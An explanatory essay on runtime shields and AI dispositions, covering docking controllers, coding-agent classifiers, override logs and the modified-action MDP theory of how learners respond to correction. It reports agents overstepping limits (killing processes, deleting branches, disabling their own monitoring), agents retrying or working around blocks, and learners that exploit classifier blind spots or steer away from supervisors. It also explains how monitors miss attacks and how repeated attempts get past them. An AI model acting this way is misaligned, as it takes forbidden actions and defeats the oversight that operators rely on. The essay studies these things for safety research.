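# Do runtime shields leave a model's underlying dispositions unchanged, or make them worse?

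## What is a runtime shield, and what is a disposition?

A runtime shield is a component that checks an AI system's proposed actions while the system is running and blocks, replaces or alters any it classifies as unsafe. Aerospace engineers usually call this run time assurance, roboticists call it a safety filter, and developers of language models call it a guardrail. Shields let people use a learned controller without being able to predict everything it will do. Because a shield acts directly only on what the model does, whether it also affects what the model tends to do is a separate question.

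*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tests a shield in simulated spacecraft docking. A small craft starts at rest 100 to 150 meters from another craft and must come within 20 meters of it at a relative speed below 0.2 meters per second. Arriving faster counts as a crash. A neural network outputs a thrust at each moment, and the shield enforces a speed limit that falls as the craft gets closer. The limit is 0.2 meters per second plus about 0.002 for every meter of distance, so it is roughly 0.4 at 100 meters. When the network outputs a thrust that would break the limit, the shield sends the engines a different one that keeps the craft within it.

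The network's *proposal* is the thrust it outputs, and an *override* is a case where the shield blocks or changes a proposal. The *bare model* is the network with its shield switched off. The *shielded system* is the network and shield together, which is all the other spacecraft interacts with.

The same parts appear in a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs commands on someone's computers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which the model Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small bundles of running software). Claude also queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. A separate classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

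### How a model learns

The docking network acquired its behavior through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the learner, or agent, receives an observation (here its position and velocity), chooses an action, and gets back a number called the reward. Hamilton and colleagues gave +1 for docking, −1 for a crash, and a small amount at every step for closing the distance. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up the rewards and discounts the later ones by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

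R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Safety enters that sum only where a designer has written it into the rewards.

A neural network's policy is stored in its *weights*, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The docking controller has a few thousand of them, and a large language model has billions. Training changes the weights. If nobody changes them, the network keeps the same policy however long it runs. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a model that already works, and developers of language models do a lot of it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, they train a reward model on people's preferences between answers, then adjust the language model's weights until its answers score well. The same vocabulary fits language models well. The observation is the text so far, and the action is the next piece of text or, for a coding agent, the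 next command.

An *on-policy* learning algorithm learns from actions that the current policy chose. An *off-policy* algorithm can also learn from other actions, such as those of an older version of the policy. A shield complicates this distinction because it replaces some of the policy's actions with its own, so Hamilton and colleagues ran their experiments with one algorithm of each type.

### Kinds of shield

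The term "shield" comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Roderick Bloem and others had proposed attaching an automatically constructed shield to a system to enforce safety properties while it ran. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017; conference version 2018) brought the idea and the term to reinforcement learning.

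Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters and must never overflow. An open valve may let in 2 liters per second while nothing flows out, and the valve has to keep any setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 liters could therefore fill the tank before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. Below that level, the shield does not need to intervene to prevent overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues call this property minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could lead to a violation that nothing later can prevent.

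This kind of shield can act before the agent does, removing unsafe actions and leaving the agent to choose among the rest. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this action masking. Because the agent never proposes an unsafe action, there are no overrides to count.

Alternatively, the shield comes after the agent, which can propose any action, and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. The replacement may come from a backup controller, in a design engineers call *simplex*. The learned controller stays in charge until its next action would put the system in a state where the backup could no longer keep it safe. Then the backup, which is usually cruder and less efficient, takes over. For a pendulum that must stay upright, Hamilton and colleagues had the shield simulate the proposed action and then up to 100 further steps under the backup. If any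 simulated step broke the constraint, the backup took over immediately.

A *projection* shield looks instead for the safe action nearest to the proposal. If a is the proposal and φ(s, ã) = 1 means that action ã has passed the safety check in state s, the shield solves

minimize dist(a, ã) subject to φ(s, ã) = 1.

The docking task in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses this type of projection filter. The target craft sits inside a forbidden sphere with a 5-meter radius, and the docking point is 3 meters outside the sphere. The filter changes each thrust command as little as it can while keeping the approaching craft out of the sphere. A simplex override, by contrast, may be completely different from the command the controller proposed.

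Any proof of safety here depends on a model of the system. Krasowski and colleagues require that the model cover every safety-relevant feature of the real dynamics, and they hold that provably safe methods do not apply where no such model exists. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that spacecraft filters now constrain position, velocity, attitude, temperature and power together, but still certify safety only under an assumed model.

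No equations define which text is harmful or which commands are destructive, so shields for language models mostly rely on trained classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. A fast check answers yes or no to each risky action, and a slower check with written reasoning re-examines the actions that the fast one flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into approval. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system escalates to a human. The full pipeline wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents only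 about nine cases, but it falls far short of the guarantee in the water tank example.

Other shields act on the model's internal activity. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) trained a small network to predict from this activity whether the text a language model is generating will become offensive. When the prediction crosses a threshold, their method steers the activity toward a safer continuation; a simpler version stops the text. Neither version changes the model's weights. Researchers call this wider family of methods *inference-time alignment*. Steering makes it harder to identify the model's own proposal, because the correction comes before the model has finished making one.

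### Dispositions

Philosophers have long argued about what it means for a thing to be disposed to do something it is not doing. The standard example, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a fragile glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it. If the glass is wrapped in packing material, it survives being struck, but most people would say that it is as fragile as before and that the packing merely *masks* the disposition. By contrast, when glassblowers anneal a newly made joint, an example David Lewis mentions in *Finkish Dispositions*, they make the joint itself less fragile.

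A fair first question is whether a shield only protects a model, as packing protects glass, or changes the model itself, as annealing strengthens glass. The comparison with glass leaves out a third possibility, that a model which learns while shielded becomes more fragile.

Not everyone accepts the usual verdict on the packed glass. The philosophers Choi and Gundersen hold that it is no longer disposed to break when struck. What it has is a disposition to break when struck *without the packing*. For practical purposes little hangs on this, since both sides agree about what would happen to the glass once someone unpacked it. A definition can avoid the dispute by mentioning the packing outright. A model's *disposition*, then, is what the bare model would do across a stated range of situations, measured as the probability of each kind of behavior. If situation s turns up with frequency D(s),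 and the bare model does B in that situation with probability π(B | s), its disposition toward B over the range is

P(B) = Σ D(s) · π(B | s).

The phrase "stated range" matters because a measured rate depends on which situations the test includes. In one of Anthropic's logged incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. If an agent oversteps in this way on 2% of vague requests and never on precise ones, a test in which half the requests are vague gives a rate of 1%, and a test in which a tenth are vague gives 0.2%. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes existing measurements because a single score depends on this mix, and because such scores often confuse a tendency with an ability or with a mechanism that makes the model refuse. The paper's own method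 estimates a tendency separately from the demands of each task, and estimates from one set of questions predicted behavior on tasks the method had not used. This is encouraging, but rare and destructive behavior will be harder to measure than the tendencies tested, which were mild ones, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, that the researchers induced on purpose.

The definition doesn't depend on what a model wants. Nobody thinks the docking controller, with its two layers of 64 units each, wants to crash, but it can still have a high probability of proposing too much thrust. Similarly, Anthropic's engineers list four reasons their coding agent might take a dangerous action: excess eagerness to help, an honest mistake about what the action will affect, hostile instructions planted in something it has read, and a goal of its own. The classifier blocks the action in all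 four cases. The cause does matter for predicting behavior outside the tested range, where two models with equal rates of unsafe proposals inside that range may behave differently.

The *attempt rate* is how often a model proposes something unsafe, whether or not the shield stops it. Override logs give an estimate of it, but they omit unsafe proposals that the shield misses. The rate may differ from the bare model's, because a shielded agent sometimes acts just after receiving a refusal and the reason for it, and the bare model never receives one.

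### Whether the model is still learning

Arguments about shields often run together circumstances that have little in common.

In the simplest case, training is over, so the model's weights are fixed and the shield corrects the actions it proposes. Alshiekh and colleagues see an advantage in placing the shield after the agent, because the shield then works with a fixed policy and the agent needs no information about it.

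When the model learns while the shield is active, the shield's corrections can affect the policy itself. Suppose the docking network proposes full thrust, the shield brakes, and the craft docks and earns its +1. The training algorithm can credit that reward to the full thrust the network proposed or to the braking that happened, and it can also subtract a penalty because the shield stepped in. Researchers have tried all of these, and the choice determines how each correction affects the next version of the policy.

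In a third, slower and less visible route, a finished model runs behind a shield, the system stores what the model did, and a developer later trains a model on the records. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 drew only on accounts that had agreed to the use of their data for training and analysis. Transcripts containing blocked commands, refusals and second attempts can therefore enter a later model's training, though the agreement doesn't establish that Anthropic trained on those particular sessions. One product can be in more than one of these situations within a year, so a claim that "the shield doesn't change the model" needs a date and a version.

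### The worries, and the case for ignoring them

One worry, called *hiding*, is that people will take a shielded system's clean record as evidence about the model itself and won't notice a harmful tendency until the model runs without its shield.

Shielding may also lead to *altered reinforcement*. If the shield always turns an unsafe proposal into a safe action, and the proposal then earns that action's reward, training doesn't discourage the proposal and may even strengthen it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) says that when the shield is treated as part of the environment, as is common, "the agent learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment."

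*Dependence* is the worry that the model comes to need the shield to be safe, or even to do its job. Hamilton and colleagues test for this by evaluating the agent with the shield on and then off, and looking for a large drop in return or success. Developers can become dependent too, if they don't repair the model because the shield is there.

An opposing view is that only the shielded system's behavior matters. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that under one of their schemes the agent "never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions," because the shield catches them, so the shield has to stay on after training. This view has precedent in safety engineering, which assesses a system in its context of use, as McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. For a self-driving car, that context includes the road layout, the speed limits and the weather.

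Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology in March 2024. They point out that a phishing email can be identical to an ordinary email. Only the page it links to is malicious, and the model never sees that page, so work on the model can't settle whether writing the email was safe. But their essay is mainly about misuse by people, and they say the argument applies less strongly to other failures, including accidents. An agent that deletes a stranger's training jobs is much closer to an accident. A May 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful.

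How strong the objection is depends on how good the shield is and whether it is always on. Users can switch out of Claude Code's auto mode, and its classifier misses some dangerous commands. If a model proposes dangerous actions at rate a and the shield misses a fixed share m of them, harmful actions get through at rate a × m. If m is 17% and the model makes one dangerous proposal per thousand actions, the shield lets through 1.7 harmful actions per ten thousand. If the model's rate doubles and the shield stays the same, the harm doubles too. So unless m is zero, even someone who cares only about the shielded system has a reason to ask how the model behaves without the shield.

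## Does a shield hide what a finished model tends to do?

Once training has ended and nobody changes the weights, a shield cannot alter a model's disposition. It does make the disposition harder to observe, because people mostly see what the shield lets through and have to infer what the model would have done without it.

### Two models with the same record

Suppose model A makes an unsafe proposal on 2% of its tasks, behind a shield that catches 95% of them. Model B does so on 0.2% of tasks, behind a shield that catches only half. In 10,000 tasks, this happens:

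| | Unsafe proposals | Overrides | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Model A after its rate doubles | 400 | 380 | 20 |

Both shielded systems fail on 0.1% of tasks, so someone who saw only the last column would rate A and B as equally safe, even though A's disposition is ten times worse.

Now let A's rate double, perhaps because its developer has released an update under the same name. Harm doubles too, so the change does reach the last column, but it is hard to detect there. A tester who wants an 80% chance of telling two rates p₁ and p₂ apart, at the usual 5% significance level, needs roughly

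n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

tests in each group. Telling 2% from 4% on the bare model takes about 1,100 tests per group. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% on the shielded system takes about 23,500. A shield that misses a share m of unsafe proposals multiplies both rates by m, which shrinks the top of the fraction by about m and the bottom by m². The number of tests therefore grows by about 1/m, here a factor of twenty. The better the shield, the longer it takes to notice from outcomes alone that the model behind it has become worse. Behind a perfect shield, nobody would ever notice.

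Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested *LEANGUARD*, a shield that checks an agent's commands against rules written in a language for machine-checked proofs. In one set of tests, attackers planted instructions in the material that five Qwen models read while working. Without the shield, the attacks succeeded 3.1% of the time against the smallest model and 37.0% against one about eleven times its size. With the shield, the rates were 1.7% and 4.9%, so a twelvefold difference shrank to a threefold one. Part of the original difference came from ability, since the smallest model completed only 20% of harmless tasks and the larger one 67%. Still, someone who saw only the shielded rates would underestimate how easily an attacker could redirect the larger model without the shield.

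### What a log of overrides adds

However, a shield that records its overrides can reveal a disposition that people would otherwise discover only through harm. The table's middle column shows 190 recorded overrides per 10,000 tasks for model A, compared with 10 harmful actions. Detecting the doubling from those records takes about 1,200 tasks per group, almost as few as on the bare model. Testing on that scale would lead to about 70 harmful actions with the bare model and three or four with the shield.

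In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues blocked agents from making moves in Atari games that the researchers had declared catastrophic, such as letting the paddle in Pong drift close to the bottom of the screen. A human did the blocking at first, and then a classifier trained to imitate the human took over. The researchers note that the number of blocked attempts shows how many catastrophes the agent would have caused with blocking turned off. An agent that had mastered Pong but was still learning attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode. With learning switched off, the rate was 0.003, and it fell to zero when the agent also always took its most probable action instead of choosing at random according to its probabilities. The agent's weights were fixed in the last two cases, so even a finished model's attempt rate depends on how its operator sets it to choose actions.

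All of this assumes that engineers store each of the model's original proposals next to its correction. A projection filter that adjusts a thrust command, or a method that steers a language model's internal activity, can correct a model thousands of times, and without that record only a smooth flight path or some inoffensive text remains. Action masking leaves no original proposal to store, because it removes the forbidden actions before the model chooses.

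A logged block, by contrast, can provide a useful record of the agent's behavior. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who use the company's models, advises against automatically retrying a blocked workflow. It recommends preserving the agent's commands and the request identifiers, and showing the error to whoever is responsible for the task. The monitoring system can also alert the team running the project. It is a weaker shield because it runs alongside the agent, so an action may finish before the system stops the session.

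The record is only as reliable as the monitoring that produces it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Reading attempt rates

An override count gives an attempt rate only after a correction for the shield's errors. If a model makes unsafe proposals at rate a, and the shield catches a share c of them and wrongly blocks a share f of the safe ones, the override rate b is

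b = ca + f(1 − a), which gives a = (b − f) / (c − f).

Anthropic estimates that c is about 83% and f is 0.4% for Claude Code's classifier. Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 proposed actions are unsafe. The classifier blocks about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions. If the agent's unsafe rate doubles, total blocks rise from 48 to about 57. Someone watching only the total could easily attribute that increase of about a sixth to heavier use.

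False alarms alone might explain at least one published block rate. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But if the 0.4% false-alarm rate held at Gusto, a session of 26 actions would have a one-in-ten chance of containing a mistaken block even if the agent never proposed anything unsafe. Someone would have to read a sample of the blocked actions to estimate how many were unsafe.

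The number of blocked actions also depends on who checks them. Anthropic describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's actions during a coding session, and the organizers swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. At those rates, a company that replaced human approval with the classifier would record about six and a half times as many blocks of dangerous commands, with no change in the model. The testers also became less careful, catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Judged by refusals alone, the agent would have seemed to grow safer as it worked.

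The number of commands a shield blocks can overstate the harm it prevents. In a separate experiment, Sankar and colleagues gave each of the five models 278 customer-service tasks under three conditions: no shield, a shield that only refused, and a shield that also explained its refusals. The unshielded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden commands, counting only those that changed something. The shield blocked 1,702 commands across the other two conditions, but that total comes from twice as many runs and includes 551 invalid commands, many repeats of commands the shield had already refused, and 164 commands that broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own.

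The share of tasks with at least one override is usually a better measure of what a finished model tends to do than the number of overrides. If the shield does nothing until it blocks something, everything before the first override is as likely with the shield on as with it off. Later overrides also depend on how the model reacts to being blocked.

A falling attempt rate is particularly hard to interpret, because the model may be proposing safer actions or proposing unsafe ones that the shield doesn't recognize. Saunders and colleagues saw the second in the game Road Runner, where an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level. Their classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames, deaths climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to wait for its pursuer in a corner of the screen where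 the classifier failed to recognize the danger, so a log of blocked moves would not have included those deaths.

That agent was still learning, so it could find the gap by trial and error. A finished model can't learn this way from one task to the next, but its successor may have different habits while the shield stays the same. The remedy is to look for gaps by inspecting a sample of what the shield allowed. Sankar and colleagues had another language model check the commands that had gone through for broken rules. It flagged 9.7% of unshielded tasks and 6.5% of those in which the shield explained its refusals. The researchers audited 88 flagged tasks from the second group and found some requirements that their formal rules didn't cover, but also clear mistakes by the checking model. Its error rate therefore needs checking too.

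### Switching the shield off

The most direct test is to run the same tasks with the shield on and then off, and record the attempt rate both times. The difference between the two rates is the shield's effect. Hamilton and colleagues did this with every controller they trained, freezing the weights and running the finished policy 100 times in each condition. If an agent could do real damage, the unshielded runs should take place in a simulation or on an isolated computer.

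The clearest published comparison for commercial coding agents is one that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It used 72 scenarios with planted instructions, each run ten times. Attacks on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the coding tool Codex, succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. In Auto-review, a second agent approves or denies any action that would leave the *sandbox*, the restricted area where the first agent normally works. Attacks on three Claude models succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time with no additional safeguards and 0% with auto mode.

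On these scenarios, the unshielded Claude models were safer than the shielded GPT-5.6 Sol. It is impossible to tell whether Claude's own shield added anything, because 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and it notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review.

The comparison also gives a rough catch rate for Auto-review, which stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that it denied 99.3% of the planted-instruction cases in OpenAI's own synthetic tests. Both figures can be right, because the attacks were different and an action that stays inside the sandbox never reaches the reviewer. A catch rate, like a disposition, therefore has to be stated for a particular range of situations.

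It's hard to judge a shield's effect unless the tasks being compared are the same. Anthropic studied real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, so the gap could reflect differences in the tasks as well as the shield.

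#### What the test can miss

Switching off a shield changes the situations a model meets. An unshielded agent that deletes a database does the rest of the task without it, while an agent whose shield blocked the deletion still has the database and a record of the refusal in its history. Some shields change the situation even before they block an action. Claude Code's auto mode scans what the agent reads and, according to Anthropic, adds a warning when the material looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Turning off auto mode also removes this warning, which could change what the agent proposes next.

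Chance can also look like an effect of the shield. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, the largest model completed 75.9% of tasks when the shield merely refused and 71.2% when it also explained why. The refusal-only runs solved 43 tasks that the runs with explanations failed. In 35 of those tasks, the agent in the failed run never received a refusal, so an explanation can't have caused the failure. The models and the simulated customers chose their words partly at random, so results could differ between runs even with the same shield.

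Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this noise by asking unchanged models the same questions twice. On one set of 180 questions, the two results typically differed by about three percentage points. The set consists of 30 questions in six wordings each, and Kaplan counts only 30 independent questions because a model tends to answer all six wordings alike. By the same reasoning, the 1,100 tests in the earlier calculation must be 1,100 separate situations.

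Replays of old incidents need the same caution. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes rerunning a small set of cases in which a long-running model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also notes that the model may not misbehave in the same way on a rerun. Cases selected because something went wrong will tend to go better the second time with or without the new safeguards, so the replay should include runs without them.

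The bare model is also sometimes hard to define. Kaplan trained a Qwen model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked it new medical questions. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, 2% of its answers were harmful, compared with 42% when reasoning was switched off. The weights were the same in both cases. Reasoning hid the harmful tendency much as a shield would, although it isn't a shield, because the model produces it. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and someone who had tested this model only with reasoning on would not have expected the 42% rate. A measurement of disposition should therefore include the model's settings in its stated range.

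Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models examined, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such an internal difference needn't affect what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, finds that how well a model recognizes a test can differ substantially from how much it changes its behavior as a result. In Kaplan's study, the questions that looked most like tests revealed no less drift than the others, though Kaplan doesn't rule out an effect.

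Comparing runs with and without the shield partly solves this problem, because a model that behaves too well in both may still show the difference the shield makes. The comparison doesn't correct the estimate of how often the unshielded model misbehaves. It also fails if the model can tell that the shield is missing, for instance because the instructions mention that nobody is checking permissions. Neither run will reveal misbehavior that depends on prompt cues the test leaves out.

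### What a finished model does after a block

A language model's behavior can change during a task even when its weights are fixed, because its next action depends on the text so far. After a shield overrides an action, that text includes a refusal. The model may retry, find another way, ask for help or give up. Running the model without the shield on ordinary tasks won't show which it does. A tester can find out by giving the model a transcript that ends in a refusal and seeing what it proposes next.

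Trębacz and colleagues published reassuring figures on this point for Codex. In what they call an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. After four denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. They say that, more generally, the agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

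The reviewer also turned down 0.9% of a sample of requests that users had approved, so some of the seven may have been harmless. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the agent is told that after a denial it should find a "materially safer path" or stop and ask. Anthropic gives Claude a similar instruction, and adds that it should not try to work around the block. Good conduct after a denial is therefore evidence of how the model behaves with that instruction, and a developer who builds a shield without such an instruction may get different results.

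Smaller models do worse, especially when the refusal doesn't include a reason. In the tests by Sankar and colleagues, a model with 2 billion parameters was blocked 271 times while attempting 141 distinct forbidden actions, nearly two tries per action. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, the same model was blocked 144 times over 104 actions. Across all five models, agents later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly when given explanations, for example after asking the customer to confirm, compared with 5.5% without explanations. That share is still small, though some of the refused actions could never have become acceptable.

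*MENTOR* (2026) describes agents that repeat a blocked command, or try other forbidden ones, until they reach their step limit. In one of the systems it examines, the shield contributes to this problem. The language model that judges each command is given a history of allowed commands but not blocked ones, so it often repeats the same explanation and the agent repeats the same attempt. *MENTOR*'s own shield suggests an exact command that it would allow. A high count of blocked commands can therefore result from an unhelpful error message as much as from a dangerous model.

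More capable models raise the opposite concern. OpenAI reports that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model it tried out internally in 2026 often kept going and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to keep better track of its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time.

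A shield is less effective against an agent that keeps trying. If a shield misses a share m of unsafe proposals and an agent attempts the same thing k times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ᵏ. If m is 5%, that chance is 5% for one attempt and 40% for ten. The formula assumes the attempts are independent, which is only roughly right. Repeating an identical command will usually get the same refusal, while an agent that learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. This is a good reason to limit retries, as Anthropic does after three blocks in a row and Trębacz and colleagues do by stopping a session after repeated denials. Without a limit, if model A from the opening example tried each unsafe action up to ten times, it would cause harm on about 0.8% of its tasks instead of 0.1%, with the same weights and the same shield.

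## What does a learner make of having its actions corrected?

Once a model has finished training, a shield can override its actions any number of times without changing its weights. During training, however, each override changes the data used to compute the next policy. The effect depends on the training algorithm's update rule, and small differences between rules can lead to very different behavior.

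Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average payoff of outdoor work to 0.5, which is less than the robot earns indoors, so it has a reason to stay inside. The operators only wanted to keep it dry, but their interruptions have changed the task it is learning. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce another bias.

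They looked for learners that would neither avoid nor seek interruptions. They treated an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's policy rather than an event in the warehouse. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this idea to almost any kind of correction.

### The policy as written and the policy as executed

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P_S(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a) and the discount factor γ. Whatever action the policy chooses is the action that happens. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption by adding an action-selection function, P_A. The result is a *modified-action Markov decision process*:

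(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

Here P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the learner's policy is π. Without a shield, this equals π(a | s).

Langlois and Everitt call the bare model's policy π the *virtual policy* and the distribution of actions the shielded system executes the *empirical policy*. Suppose a docking network proposes full thrust 80% of the time, coasting 15% and braking 5%, and the shield turns every full thrust into braking. The empirical policy then brakes 85% of the time and coasts 15%, while the virtual policy still proposes full thrust 80% of the time.

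P_A takes the whole policy as input, not only the current proposal, so the definition covers a supervisor who tries the policy in a simulator or inspects a network's internal activity before letting it act. It also covers unintended changes, such as those caused by a worn motor or by damage that makes a robot move at random.

Training could favor evading a shield in two ways. A learner has an *adversarial state incentive* if training favors policies that steer toward states with less correction, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It has an *adversarial policy incentive* if training favors changing the actions it proposes, or other features of its policy, so that they don't trigger an override. "Incentive" here refers to which policies the algorithm selects, not to what the learner wants.

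### Four learning rules

Three of the four rules that Langlois and Everitt analyze keep a table of values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows when the system carries out action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves the entry for the executed action toward

r + γ × V(s′),

where r is the reward it has just received and V(s′) is its estimate of what the next state is worth. The policy then picks the action with the highest entry, apart from some random exploration. The three rules differ only in how they calculate V(s′). The fourth has no table.

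| Rule | How it values the next state | What it converges to | Steers away from correction? | Changes proposals to avoid correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Highest entry for any action there | Best policy for the task without a shield | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | Entry for an action drawn from π | Best policy for the task without a shield | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | Entry for the action actually executed | A policy that allows for later overrides but not the current one, if it converges | Yes | No |
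| Reward maximization | Doesn't; it scores whole policies | Best policy for the task with the shield | Yes | Yes |

**Q-learning** assumes that the best available action will come next. Its table converges to the solution of the Bellman optimality equation,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A doesn't appear anywhere in this equation, so the solution is the same with a shield as without one. The shield therefore leaves the learner with the disposition that unshielded training would have produced. If the reward function is sound, that is good news, because the policy will also work once the shield is gone. If the reward function has a flaw, the policy will exploit it, and the shield will do nothing to train that out.

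Sarsa normally values the next state by the action that comes next, whether or not it is the best one. Under a shield, the next action could be either the one the policy proposes or the one the system carries out. *Virtual Sarsa* uses the proposed action. As exploration fades, that is almost always the action with the highest estimated value, so the calculation becomes the same as in Q-learning.

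*Empirical Sarsa* updates its value estimates using the executed action. If the shield forces a poor action in some state, that state gets a low value, and the learner avoids it. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with two states and γ = 0.5. Staying in the first state earns 0.9 per step, for a discounted total of 1.8. Moving to the second earns 1 per step, for a total of 2, but an operator sometimes interrupts the learner there. If the interruptions come at least half the time, the total falls to 1.75 or less. Q-learning still moves to the second state, while Sarsa stays in the first.

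Empirical Sarsa, however, chooses its current action by comparing the table entries as though the system would carry out whichever action it picks. It accounts for future overrides but not a current one, and this inconsistency can prevent it from settling on any policy. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the override occurs only if the policy chooses a particular action with certainty. Until then, that action looks best and the policy moves toward it. Once the policy always chooses it, the override substitutes a worse action, another option looks better, and the policy moves away.

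Reward maximization does not use the structure of the task. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many slightly different policies, adds up the reward each one earns, and shifts toward those that earned the most. Overrides affect these totals like everything else, so training favors any policy that loses less reward to them. Such a policy might propose safer actions, but it might also avoid the supervisor or deceive it.

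### A supervisor that runs a simulation first

To compare the rules, Langlois and Everitt built a small game called Simulation-Oversight. The learner chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time the game sends it to the other one. In either place it can complete the task as intended, which earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, or exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Aborting always earns −3.

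When the learner reaches reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation before letting it act. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces an abort. Langlois and Everitt trained each learner 100 times, with ten million steps per run, and each learner ended with the same policy every time. The average rewards below follow from the payoffs and the 10% of choices that the game reverses.

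| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| *Intended behavior* | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

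Q-learning and virtual Sarsa never stop trying to exploit the flaw, even though the supervisor catches them almost every time. The −3 goes to the table entry for aborting, because that is the action the system carried out, and the entry for exploiting in reality stays at 3. The table contains that 3 only because the supervisor sometimes lets the exploit through. These learners acted at random 10% of the time during training, so in about one check in fifteen the simulated policy did something other than exploit.

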